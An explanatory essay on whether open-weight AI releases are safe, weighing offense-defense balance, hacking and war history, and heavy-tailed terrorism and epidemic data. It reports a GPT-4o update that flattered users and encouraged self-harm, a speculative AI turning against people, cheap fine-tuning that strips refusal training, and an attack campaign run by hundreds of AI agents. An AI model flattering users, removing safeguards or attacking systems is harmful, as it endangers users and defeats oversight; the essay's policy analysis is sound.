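# Rare irreversible attacks and the limits of average offense-defense balance in judging open-weight AI release

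## The claim and its terms

A developer openly releases an AI model by publishing its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it without asking permission. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about which models are safe to release this way. Many people judge by the harm seen so far. They argue that attackers and defenders both get the better model, and that if losses to fraud and hacking have been bearable until now, the next release will probably be bearable too. Critics answer that this record consists of common and mostly recoverable harms, so it gives little information about a deliberately engineered pandemic or any other attack that could do irreversible harm by succeeding once. People use most of the terms in this debate loosely. One of them, "offense-defense balance", comes from the study of war.

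### Open-weight models

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

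Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

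People want open weights for good reasons. A user with suitable hardware can work offline, keep private data on the premises and retrain the model for a purpose its developer never considered. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers whose phones diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without a signal. Researchers gain as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that some research into how models work inside needs direct access to the weights. (Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, a company that publishes leading open-weight models itself.)

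Anyone who holds a model's weights also controls its safeguards. Developers protect a model mainly by surrounding it with filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers, and by training the model itself to refuse. Users cannot reach the filters on the developer's servers, but they can leave them out when they run the model on their own machines. Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it goes wherever the model goes, but further training, or fine-tuning, can change the weights again. Fine-tuning is also the ordinary way to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,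 Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that tamper-resistance can at most make the work onerous.

Two things qualify this. First, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is less to unlock. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable protections available, but note that a user can still give the model the missing information when running it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering did well in several studies of biological knowledge but was ineffective in one attempt on an OpenAI model. Second, the largest models need a great deal of costly hardware to run or retrain, which for now concentrates the risk among people with money and skill. But once one such group strips the safeguards and publishes the altered model, people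 with far fewer resources can download it.

A developer also cannot take an open model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone because all users reached the model through OpenAI. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but nobody could have disabled the copies already on other people's computers. Hosting sites can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier for casual users, but hardly one for a motivated user who has a saved copy or knows somebody who has. An improved version helps only where people choose to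 install it, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which puts it about three months behind the best closed models. Moonshot published the weights in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*), far too many for a home computer. The leading American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. As Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Chinese developers publish most of the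 other strong open-weight models, including Z.ai with its GLM series, DeepSeek, and Alibaba with Qwen.

### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war developed the idea of an offense-defense balance to explain when states feel driven to attack one another. Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) is one of its founding texts, and Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann made it more exact twenty years later in "What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?" (1998). In its usual form it is a ratio of costs:

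balance = (what it costs the attacker to succeed) ÷ (what it costs the defender to prevent that)

An offense-defense ratio above one favors defense, and a ratio below one favors offense. An essay on the blog The Course Correct gives an example in which an invented country, Countryland, wants to seize half the territory of Nationplace, which is mountainous and hard to invade. If the invasion would cost three times what Nationplace must spend to stop it, the balance is 3:1 in favor of defense.

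| Attacker | Target | Aim | Attacker's cost : defender's cost | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Nationplace | Seize half the territory | 3:1 | Defense |
| Countryland | Nationplace | Seize all of it | 1:1 | Neither |
| Countryland | Stateground, an exposed coastal country | Invade | 1:2 | Offense |
| Nationplace | Countryland | Seize half the territory | 1:6 | Offense |

The weapons and technology are the same in the first two rows. Only the aim differs, which matters because Nationplace has a small population that it would have to spread thin to hold the whole country. In the last row the two countries switch roles, and the advantage shifts from three to one for the defender to six to one for the attacker. So the claim that "the balance favors defense" is incomplete unless it specifies who is attacking what, and for what purpose.

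Improving one offense-defense balance can also worsen another. In the essay's continuation, Countryland builds impenetrable walls on its borders. Stateground has long held contagious biological weapons in secret but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. Countryland is now much safer from invasion but in more danger from a plague, for which the essay puts the balance at 1:50 for the sake of argument.

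How to combine many balances into one figure is an open question, and the choice of method matters. The essay tries the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root, so that 2:1 and 1:2 cancel out. Two conflicts at 3:1 and 1:50 average about 1:4, which favors offense. But if Countryland faces a hundred conflicts, ninety-nine at 3:1 and one at 1:50, the average is about 2.9:1. By this measure, Countryland looks almost as safe as it would without the plague, and that may be a fair description of its ordinary year.

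The ratio needs some adjusting to fit AI, where there is often no pair of rival states. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the defender and ask whether releasing a system puts society in more or less danger. They find that the same system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. They also suspect that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They present this as a general tendency, not a measurement.

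In practice, people usually judge the balance by average parity and typical-case evidence. Average parity means that, over many incidents, defense keeps pace with offense and typical losses do not grow. Suppose a new model halves both the cost of running a fraud campaign and the cost of detecting one. The ratio of the two costs stays the same, and if losses also stay flat, average parity holds. It can hold even though more people can now afford to commit fraud, because better detection offsets the extra attempts. Typical-case evidence comes from common incidents or average users. Examples are yearly fraud totals, counts of computer break-ins, and experiments that measure how much a model helps the average participant with a harmful task. Such evidence is plentiful and is the natural kind to use for average parity.

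### Two positions on open release

One position is that open release is acceptable if defense keeps pace with attack on average. Its supporters point out that a published model reaches everybody, and that defenders are many and mostly better funded than attackers. Tse and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, agree that defenders benefit because they can inspect and adapt an open model, run it on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, and depend less on a few closed providers. Restriction also immediately burdens researchers and small firms. Hedlin adds that an American ban would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers, whose models anyone could still download. Supporters also hold that technologies generally become safe when people use an early version, watch what goes wrong and repair it, and that most earlier technologies that seemed to favor attackers became safe this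 way. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached a related conclusion in 2024. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they became more capable.

The other position is that an average gives no protection where one success is enough and the harm is permanent. People who hold it can accept the previous paragraph's points about ordinary crime but doubt that watching and repairing can work for a catastrophe. That method requires that society survive the first failure and, for open weights, that somebody can reverse the release. *The Course Correct* makes the first point about potentially catastrophic biotechnologies and AI systems, which nobody can responsibly test on the world. Tse and colleagues propose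 a rule for assessment based on a similar idea. They would judge a closed model as its provider runs it, and an open one by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced group could draw out by retraining it. They write that whether the benefit to defenders outweighs that danger depends on whether defenses spread and adapt faster than open models improve and hostile users get hold of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives priority to worst-case testing, on the ground that the risks of a released model cross borders and cannot be reversed.

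The two positions disagree mostly about the strongest open models and the rarest attacks, not about open models in general. The framework from Tse and colleagues covers only the small group of models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk. It also warns that a series of releases, each adding a small and seemingly acceptable risk, can together increase risk substantially.

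A phishing wave and an engineered pandemic show why the two sides can look at the same figures and disagree. In phishing, a criminal poses as a bank or a colleague to get a password or a payment. Suppose criminals send a million such messages and filters stop 99 percent of them, so ten thousand arrive. If one recipient in fifty falls for the trick and loses $500, there are 200 victims and the total loss is $100,000. If the filters stop only 98 percent, the loss doubles to $200,000. The damage is proportional to the share of messages that get through, so the average is what a defender would want to know. The losses are also separate from one another. A bank can refund some of them, and reports from the first victims help block later messages.

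Now suppose, with equally invented numbers, that a hundred groups try to start a pandemic with an engineered pathogen and defenders stop ninety-nine. The success rate is again 99 percent. But the people infected by the hundredth group go on to infect others, and the death toll depends on how easily the pathogen spreads and how fast the world responds, and hardly at all on how many other attempts failed. No later payment or repair can bring back the dead. However, as in the story of Stateground, a contagious weapon can also harm the people who release it. Phishers face no similar risk. Fear of this outcome may be part of the reason such attacks have been so rare, and a sceptic can fairly count it as a defense, even though nobody budgets for it.

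## Evidence that attack and defense have stayed in rough balance

People who expect defense to keep pace with attack can point to several centuries of history. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) uses data on computers, war and biology to argue that earlier technological revolutions left the balance between attack and defense roughly unchanged, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

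### Hacking since the 1970s

Computation has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and the attacks that followed have been expensive but bearable. Someone in that decade might well have predicted chaos if told that terrorists in 2020 would carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had produced up to then. But viruses and ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) have never endangered a large part of the online economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers in line with the growth of the economy and its gradual move online.

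Newer evidence, from a time when AI can find software flaws by itself, also favors defenders. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds flaws attackers could use to break in. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The number exploited stayed the same, so the gain came from the extra flaws that the firms found and attackers did not use. Because these firms had a head start, the result is weak evidence of what happens when everyone, including attackers, gets a model on the same day.

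The modest losses of past decades may reflect a shortage of skilled attackers as well as the strength of defenses. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most organizations are easy targets and that criminals have lacked the people to attack them all. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Until recently, a skilled person had to choose the target, write the attack and steer it through the victim's network. Such people are scarce, many prefer legal jobs in software, and the police catch some of the rest. AI changes the supply of attackers. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The agents achieved their first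 real break-in within four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

Measuring losses as a share of the online economy makes defense look stronger than it is, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. If encryption had stayed as weak as it was in the 1940s, when teams of mathematicians read enemy messages, banks and shops would have stayed off the internet, and the little activity left online would still have looked mostly safe.

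### Deaths in war since 1400

Tabarrok's longest record is a chart of war deaths as a share of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about as high in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that military technology steadily makes attack more destructive.

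O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths do not measure the balance. A balance is specific to one pair of opponents and one aim, whereas the chart of war deaths combines every war on Earth. Easy attack may also lead to more wars, while strong defense can make wars longer, as it did in the First World War. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), states fare best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. They fare worst in the middle range, where they must arm heavily and their wars are long, and somewhat better when attack has a large advantage, because wars are then frequent but short. Both sources therefore imply that the death rate could stay flat even if the balance shifted a lot.

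O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. That would fit a long-term trend toward successful conquest, although this crude comparison also reflects population growth and better administration.

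The chart's peaks show another pattern. By O'Keefe's reading, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 (0.1% of humanity), while several did so in each century afterwards. No conflict equaled the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 for about 300 years, and then two did in the twentieth century. Tabarrok answers in effect that later technology never pushed the death rate far beyond its range from 1400 to 1650. But that range already has a very high upper limit, because the period includes all of the Thirty Years' War.

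O'Keefe's reading has weaknesses too. It comes from looking at a chart, and estimates for the early centuries are uncertain. A reader commenting on the post suggested that the peaks are higher because wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, by that reader's figure, but hardly shows in a world total. If so, the peaks are still higher, but they are weaker evidence about weapons than O'Keefe supposed. O'Keefe also grants that no past war has killed much more than 1 percent of humanity, so the record alone gives no reason to think a war that kills nearly everyone is likely.

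### Cheap genome sequencing

The biological evidence is more limited. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, and Tabarrok sees no noticeable change in how often biological attacks occur or how much damage they do. This is some evidence that cheap biology isn't enough to produce bioterrorists, since otherwise a few more should have appeared by now.

But making a pathogen takes equipment and skills that reading a genome does not. Sequencing was also far too expensive for a small group for most of the period, so only the most recent price drops test the claim. And biological attacks are so rare that even a doubling of their true rate might go unnoticed for decades. Few people have attacked, but that does not show that defenders could have stopped them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage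 in biology.

### Why the balance might restore itself

Tabarrok, who calls the theory underdeveloped, proposes that the balance may be stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes invasion easier therefore also makes conquests harder to keep, and the relative power of the two sides may change little. States also copy one another's weapons, so a state that invents a better one has an incentive to find a defense against it.

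This works for opponents who have something to lose from their own methods. A person who wants to die in the attack has much less to lose. The Course Correct cites lone-wolf bioterrorism as a case in which one side is always the defender. O'Keefe worries about an AI system that turns against people, which could poison the air with little danger to itself if it no longer needed human labor.

Tabarrok later added an economic mechanism, by analogy with old predictions that the world would run out of oil. When oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker does not have to pay $200 if vegetable oil will do the job for $150. Forecasters went wrong because they projected the shortage and held everyone's adaptation constant. People make the same mistake, on this view, when they imagine a new weapon used against yesterday's defenses. Accurate long-range rifles should have made it easy to kill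 American presidents, but the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. The argument puts a ceiling on the damage:

cost of a new attack to the defender ≤ the smaller of (the value at risk) and (the price of the cheapest defense that works)

Suppose $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. If a $50 million system stops the drones, the navy will buy it, so the drones cost the navy $50 million instead of a carrier. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of defense are worth buying. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which attackers get AI and defenders don't adapt.

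The ceiling depends on how well the available defenses work, and if none works, it equals the full value at risk. It also assumes that whoever pays for the defense would bear the loss, which Murphy and Stone find is often untrue even for ordinary companies. A firm that leaks its customers' data rarely pays for the harm to them, so it spends too little on security and tends to raise spending sharply only after a breach. The mismatch would be far greater for an engineered pandemic, because almost all of the loss would fall on people outside any one company or country. A navy with other carriers can reasonably spend more on defense after losing one, but that would be too late for a society with nothing left to protect.

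O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough to destroy someone before attack and defense reach equilibrium. Stronger powers have conquered or wiped out many societies, and it did not help those societies that the conqueror later lost its edge. A state that expects its advantage to be brief has a reason to attack while it lasts.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe have a more exact argument for long-run optimism. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both increase their efforts in the same proportion, which is roughly what a better AI model available to everyone would allow. They start with a contest success function, a formula that gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

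E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the expected value of S, some measure of success. To study scaling, they raise A and D together, keeping their ratio fixed.

Their software example concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program contains N flaws. Each side searches, and one unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The attacker then finds A flaws (at most N). The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of all flaws, so that fraction of the attacker's finds are usable:

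E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side puts in five units of effort, the attacker finds five flaws. On average, the defender has also found half of those, which leaves 2.5 zero-days. The table shows the results for other levels of effort. Its last column gives the chance that the attacker gets at least one zero-day under the same assumptions, provided that each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort allows.

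| Effort by each side | Flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly all of the flaws, and most of those the attacker finds are worthless. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

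They expect the same pattern wherever four conditions hold. Fully protecting a weak point must make an attack there fail. The defender must be able to protect every weak point with enough investment. Lower investment must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. And the attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through anywhere and fail otherwise. Land warfare is one of their examples. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France would plausibly have done better.

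Missile defense probably does not follow the pattern, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would get in one another's way and could never fully protect the target. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its missile, an attacker who fires ten missiles against ten interceptors gets one through on average. If each side fires a hundred, ten get through, even though the ratio of forces and the interceptors' success rate have not changed.

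Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI that finds software flaws to favor attackers at first, and then defenders if the tools find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They add that the first period could be shorter if both sides' tools find the same flaws. Supporters of open release also point out that well-meaning users far outnumber attackers, which helps defenders in this model to the extent that those users find and repair flaws.

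### Attacks that nobody can repeat or repair

The model covers a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they had not examined this in depth, and they left attacks with pathogens to future work. In a single round, a loss the defender could recover from is no different from one that ends the contest. They also measure success by the expected number of zero-days. If each zero-day lets a thief steal a similar amount, the fall from 2.5 to 0.9 in the table cuts losses by almost two thirds. If a single zero-day is enough for a catastrophe, the attacker's chance of causing one falls only from over 99 percent to 90 percent, and the defender is hardly safer until every flaw is closed. To reach that point, the defender also has to survive the conditions in the middle rows of the table.

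Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that a defender will eventually block every attack if there are finitely many possible attacks, testers have at least some minimum chance of finding each open one in every round, and repairs work and last. The result is encouraging, but it concerns attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. If testers have a 10 percent chance of finding each open attack per round, 70 rounds are enough to block ten attacks with 99 percent confidence, and 185 rounds are enough for a million. But if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, some attack may be open at every moment even though the defender eventually blocks each one.

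Equal improvements in AI capability need not preserve average parity between attack and defense, let alone prevent catastrophes, because they can speed up attackers more than defenders. Cosandal and colleagues model flaws that stay open until defenders discover and then patch them, while attackers who use a flaw attract more attackers. In their example, the number of attackers on an open flaw grows at a net rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times. When the researchers double both sides' AI capability, the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, because attackers join twice as fast but leave no faster, while the discovery rate rises only to 0.50. The average number of exploits becomes infinite, because a few flaws that stay hidden for a long time draw enormous numbers of attackers. The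 numbers are invented, and the result depends on attackers continuing to attract more attackers indefinitely. In the paper's other model, where attackers' interest fades, the average stays finite.

The best answer on the side of parity comes from Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, because Lohn counts a single successful break-in as a failure of the defense. An attacker must get through n separate defenses, each of which fails with probability p. If there are N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

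L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Ten independent defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time hold the chance of a break-in to about one in a thousand against five attempts. Against a million attempts, 25 such defenses do the same. The number of attempts can therefore grow 200,000-fold while the defender needs only two and a half times as many layers. If the layers are good and really independent, defense can still be feasible even against an attack that must never succeed.

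This result depends mostly on the layers failing independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that one shared weakness, such as a stolen administrator's password, opens every layer at once, adding layers cannot bring the risk below 1 percent. Attackers can also learn, and Lohn considers the case in which a defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. By that formula, a lone attacker needs only about 33 attempts on average to get through all 25 layers. Defenders can then succeed only if they notice the attacker during those attempts and repair what is broken. In Lohn's example, each of 15 defenses takes about 20 attempts to beat, and defenders detect 5 percent of attempts. The chance of even one break-in by 100,000 attackers is then below 5 percent.

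This evidence does not shift Tabarrok's burden of proof for fraud, ransomware and most hacking. Defenders adapt, can usually repair the damage, and may gain more from AI than attackers do, at least where they get it first. For a pandemic or another attack that can succeed only once, the historical record is weaker evidence, partly because people can only look back on catastrophes they survived. By Lohn's formula, the parity view would be helped here by evidence on how many defenses would stand between an engineered pathogen and a pandemic, how often each fails, and whether they fail together. Some clearly could fail together, since a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear gets past both fever checks and late quarantines, and a single break in supply can hold up masks, tests and treatments.

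## Why averages miss the largest losses

An average describes a set of values well when no single value can change it much. For example, adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand adults raises the group's average height by less than a millimeter. City sizes vary far more. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives the example of the 600 largest American cities, which averaged about 166,000 inhabitants in 2000. If their sizes followed a bell curve, as heights do, the largest would have had roughly 780,000 people, but New York had 8 million.

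Losses are heavy-tailed when a few cases can make up most of the total. If the harm from misused technology is heavy-tailed, average losses that stay flat are weak evidence of safety, because most of the danger may lie in events that have not happened yet.

### One rare catastrophe among many small losses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society suffers 10,000 ordinary frauds and break-ins a year, each causing one unit of loss. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cause ten million units of loss.

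expected yearly loss = 10,000 × 1 + (1/1,000) × 10,000,000 = 20,000

The catastrophe doubles the expected loss from 10,000 to 20,000 units a year, but most people would never see it. With a 0.1 percent chance each year, the probability that a hundred years pass without one is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent. The average loss over such a period is 10,000 units a year, half the true expectation. Most of the other hundred-year periods contain one catastrophe and average 110,000, more than five times the true expectation, so no hundred-year record gives an average close to 20,000.

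If a new technology raised the yearly chance of catastrophe to 2 in 1,000, it would add 10,000 units to the expected loss, as much as all the ordinary incidents together. Even if the technology also halved ordinary crime, the total expected loss would rise from 20,000 to 25,000. But 82 percent of hundred-year records would contain no catastrophe, and the people keeping them would see only that crime had fallen by half.

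These results depend on the invented figures. If the catastrophe's yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, it would add only 1 percent to the expected loss, and doubling that chance would hardly change the total. A century without the catastrophe would not settle which figure is right, because that is the likely outcome either way.

Insurers and bank regulators often use expected shortfall instead, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst one year in a thousand. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, when losses combine ordinary incidents with a rare catastrophe, the ordinary incidents drop out of the calculation once the worst cases under study are no more common than the catastrophe. In the example, the average loss in the worst thousandth of years is about ten million units whether ordinary crime costs 5,000 units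 a year or 20,000.

### Power laws

Real losses come in every size between the ordinary and the catastrophic. The standard model for them is the power law, which gives the chance that a loss X exceeds a size x:

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α, for x of at least u

Here u is the size at which the tail begins, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Losses ten times as large are a hundred times rarer if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. The mean loss is αu/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

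| Tail exponent | Mean loss | A tenfold larger loss is rarer by | Share of expected loss from events above 1,000u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2u | 100 times | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3u | 32 times | 3% |
| 1.1 | 11u | 13 times | 50% |
| 1 | infinite | 10 times | no meaningful share |

The third row shows why a sample mean misleads when the exponent is close to one. Half of the expected loss comes from events more than a thousand times the minimum size, but only one event in 2,000 is that large. A record of 200 events has about a 90 percent chance of containing no events that large. The average of such a record will usually be far below the true mean, with no sign of the error in the data.

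When the exponent is exactly one, losses between u and 10u contribute as much to the mean as losses between 10u and 100u, and so on for every tenfold range, so the mean is infinite. The average of any actual sample is finite, but it tends to climb as the sample grows, jumping whenever a record loss occurs.

The main rival to the power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its mean is always finite and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law, but over a limited range the two can look the same. Telling them apart takes many extreme events, and for catastrophes there are few. (Some papers quote an exponent one higher than the one used here, because they describe the frequency of events of exactly size x. The figures below all use the definition above.)

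### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism data are the closest thing to a long record of deliberate attacks intended to kill. Clauset and colleagues analyzed 9,101 deadly attacks from a database that began in 1968. The attacks killed about four people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. The researchers estimated that the tail of the distribution begins at 12 deaths and has an exponent of 1.38. Within the tail, attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 24 times rarer. The mean is finite, but the average of recorded attacks converges to it slowly.

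The exponent varied with the place and the weapon. For deaths and injuries together, it was about 1.5 in poorer countries but 1.02 in the mostly rich members of the OECD. Only 19 attacks used chemical or biological weapons, and their exponent was about 0.5. They caused some 5,200 casualties, 96 percent of them in the sarin attack on Tokyo. Without Tokyo, the average falls from 274 casualties per attack to 11. Clauset and colleagues note that the database's figure for Tokyo is too high, but a much lower one would still dominate the total. They also tried to predict death tolls with an existing statistical model of which countries suffer terrorism, which uses features such as income and type of government. The model predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every attack.

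In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one in New York on September 11, 2001 was, given the record of other attacks. They removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, leaving a truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people as the largest. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the list, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in those forty years. They used three types of curve because all three fitted the data about equally well. They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021, assuming 400, 2,000 or 10,000 deadly attacks a year.

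| Tail shape | 1968–2007 | Forecast, 400 attacks a year | Forecast, 2,000 a year | Forecast, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When Clauset and Woodard also let the starting point of the power-law tail vary, their estimate of the historical probability of an attack at least as deadly as September 11 rose to 35 percent. That attack was more than five times as deadly as any other on the list, but someone who knew only about the other attacks could have given it a substantial chance. Clauset and Woodard reached a similar result when they used only data from before 2001.

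The replies published with the paper question how precise such estimates can be. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In four of six set-ups, its 90 percent confidence intervals contained the right answer nine times in ten, as they should, but in the other two they contained it only 64 and 71 percent of the time. White (2013), in a reply with the same title, doubts that the past is a good guide to rare human acts at all. In 1864 nobody had assassinated an American president, so the record implied that no president would be killed in the next forty years, but three were. A forecaster in 1902 who projected those forty years forward would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

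Clauset and Woodard grant that nobody should believe strongly in their central assumption, that every attack is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. If it is roughly right, it supports judging risk by the ordinary record. Small and large attacks would then come from the same process, so common attacks would carry information about rare ones, much as small earthquakes do about large ones. But Clauset and Woodard extrapolated only from 500 deaths to 2,749. A pandemic that killed millions would be thousands of times beyond their data, and it would spread from person to person, unlike the harm from bombs and bullets.

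### Epidemics

Contagion produces extreme outcomes easily because it multiplies. An outbreak that grows by 20 percent a day is about 240 times its original size after 30 days and about 56,000 times after 60. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that death tolls can therefore follow a power law even when growth rates vary only mildly from one epidemic to the next.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) compiled 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, which had just begun. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for almost three quarters of the deaths. From the 25 epidemics with over 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of about 0.6. To allow for errors in the historical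 figures, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 copies of the data with each toll changed by up to 20 percent, and on 10,000 more with up to seven epidemics removed. The exponent stayed below one.

An exponent below one implies an infinite expected death toll, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the world's population moves to infinity, fit the power law on that scale, and convert the result back. This gives a finite "shadow mean", so named because the data do not show it directly. For epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

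Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objects that the data cannot support this step. Stretching the scale to account for an upper limit on deaths changes even the Black Death's toll by less than 1 percent, because no recorded epidemic came close to that limit. The estimated mean therefore depends on the shape assumed for the tail beyond the observed data. For example, under a power law with a sharp upper limit and an exponent of 0.6, raising the limit tenfold raises the mean about two and a half times, with the same data.

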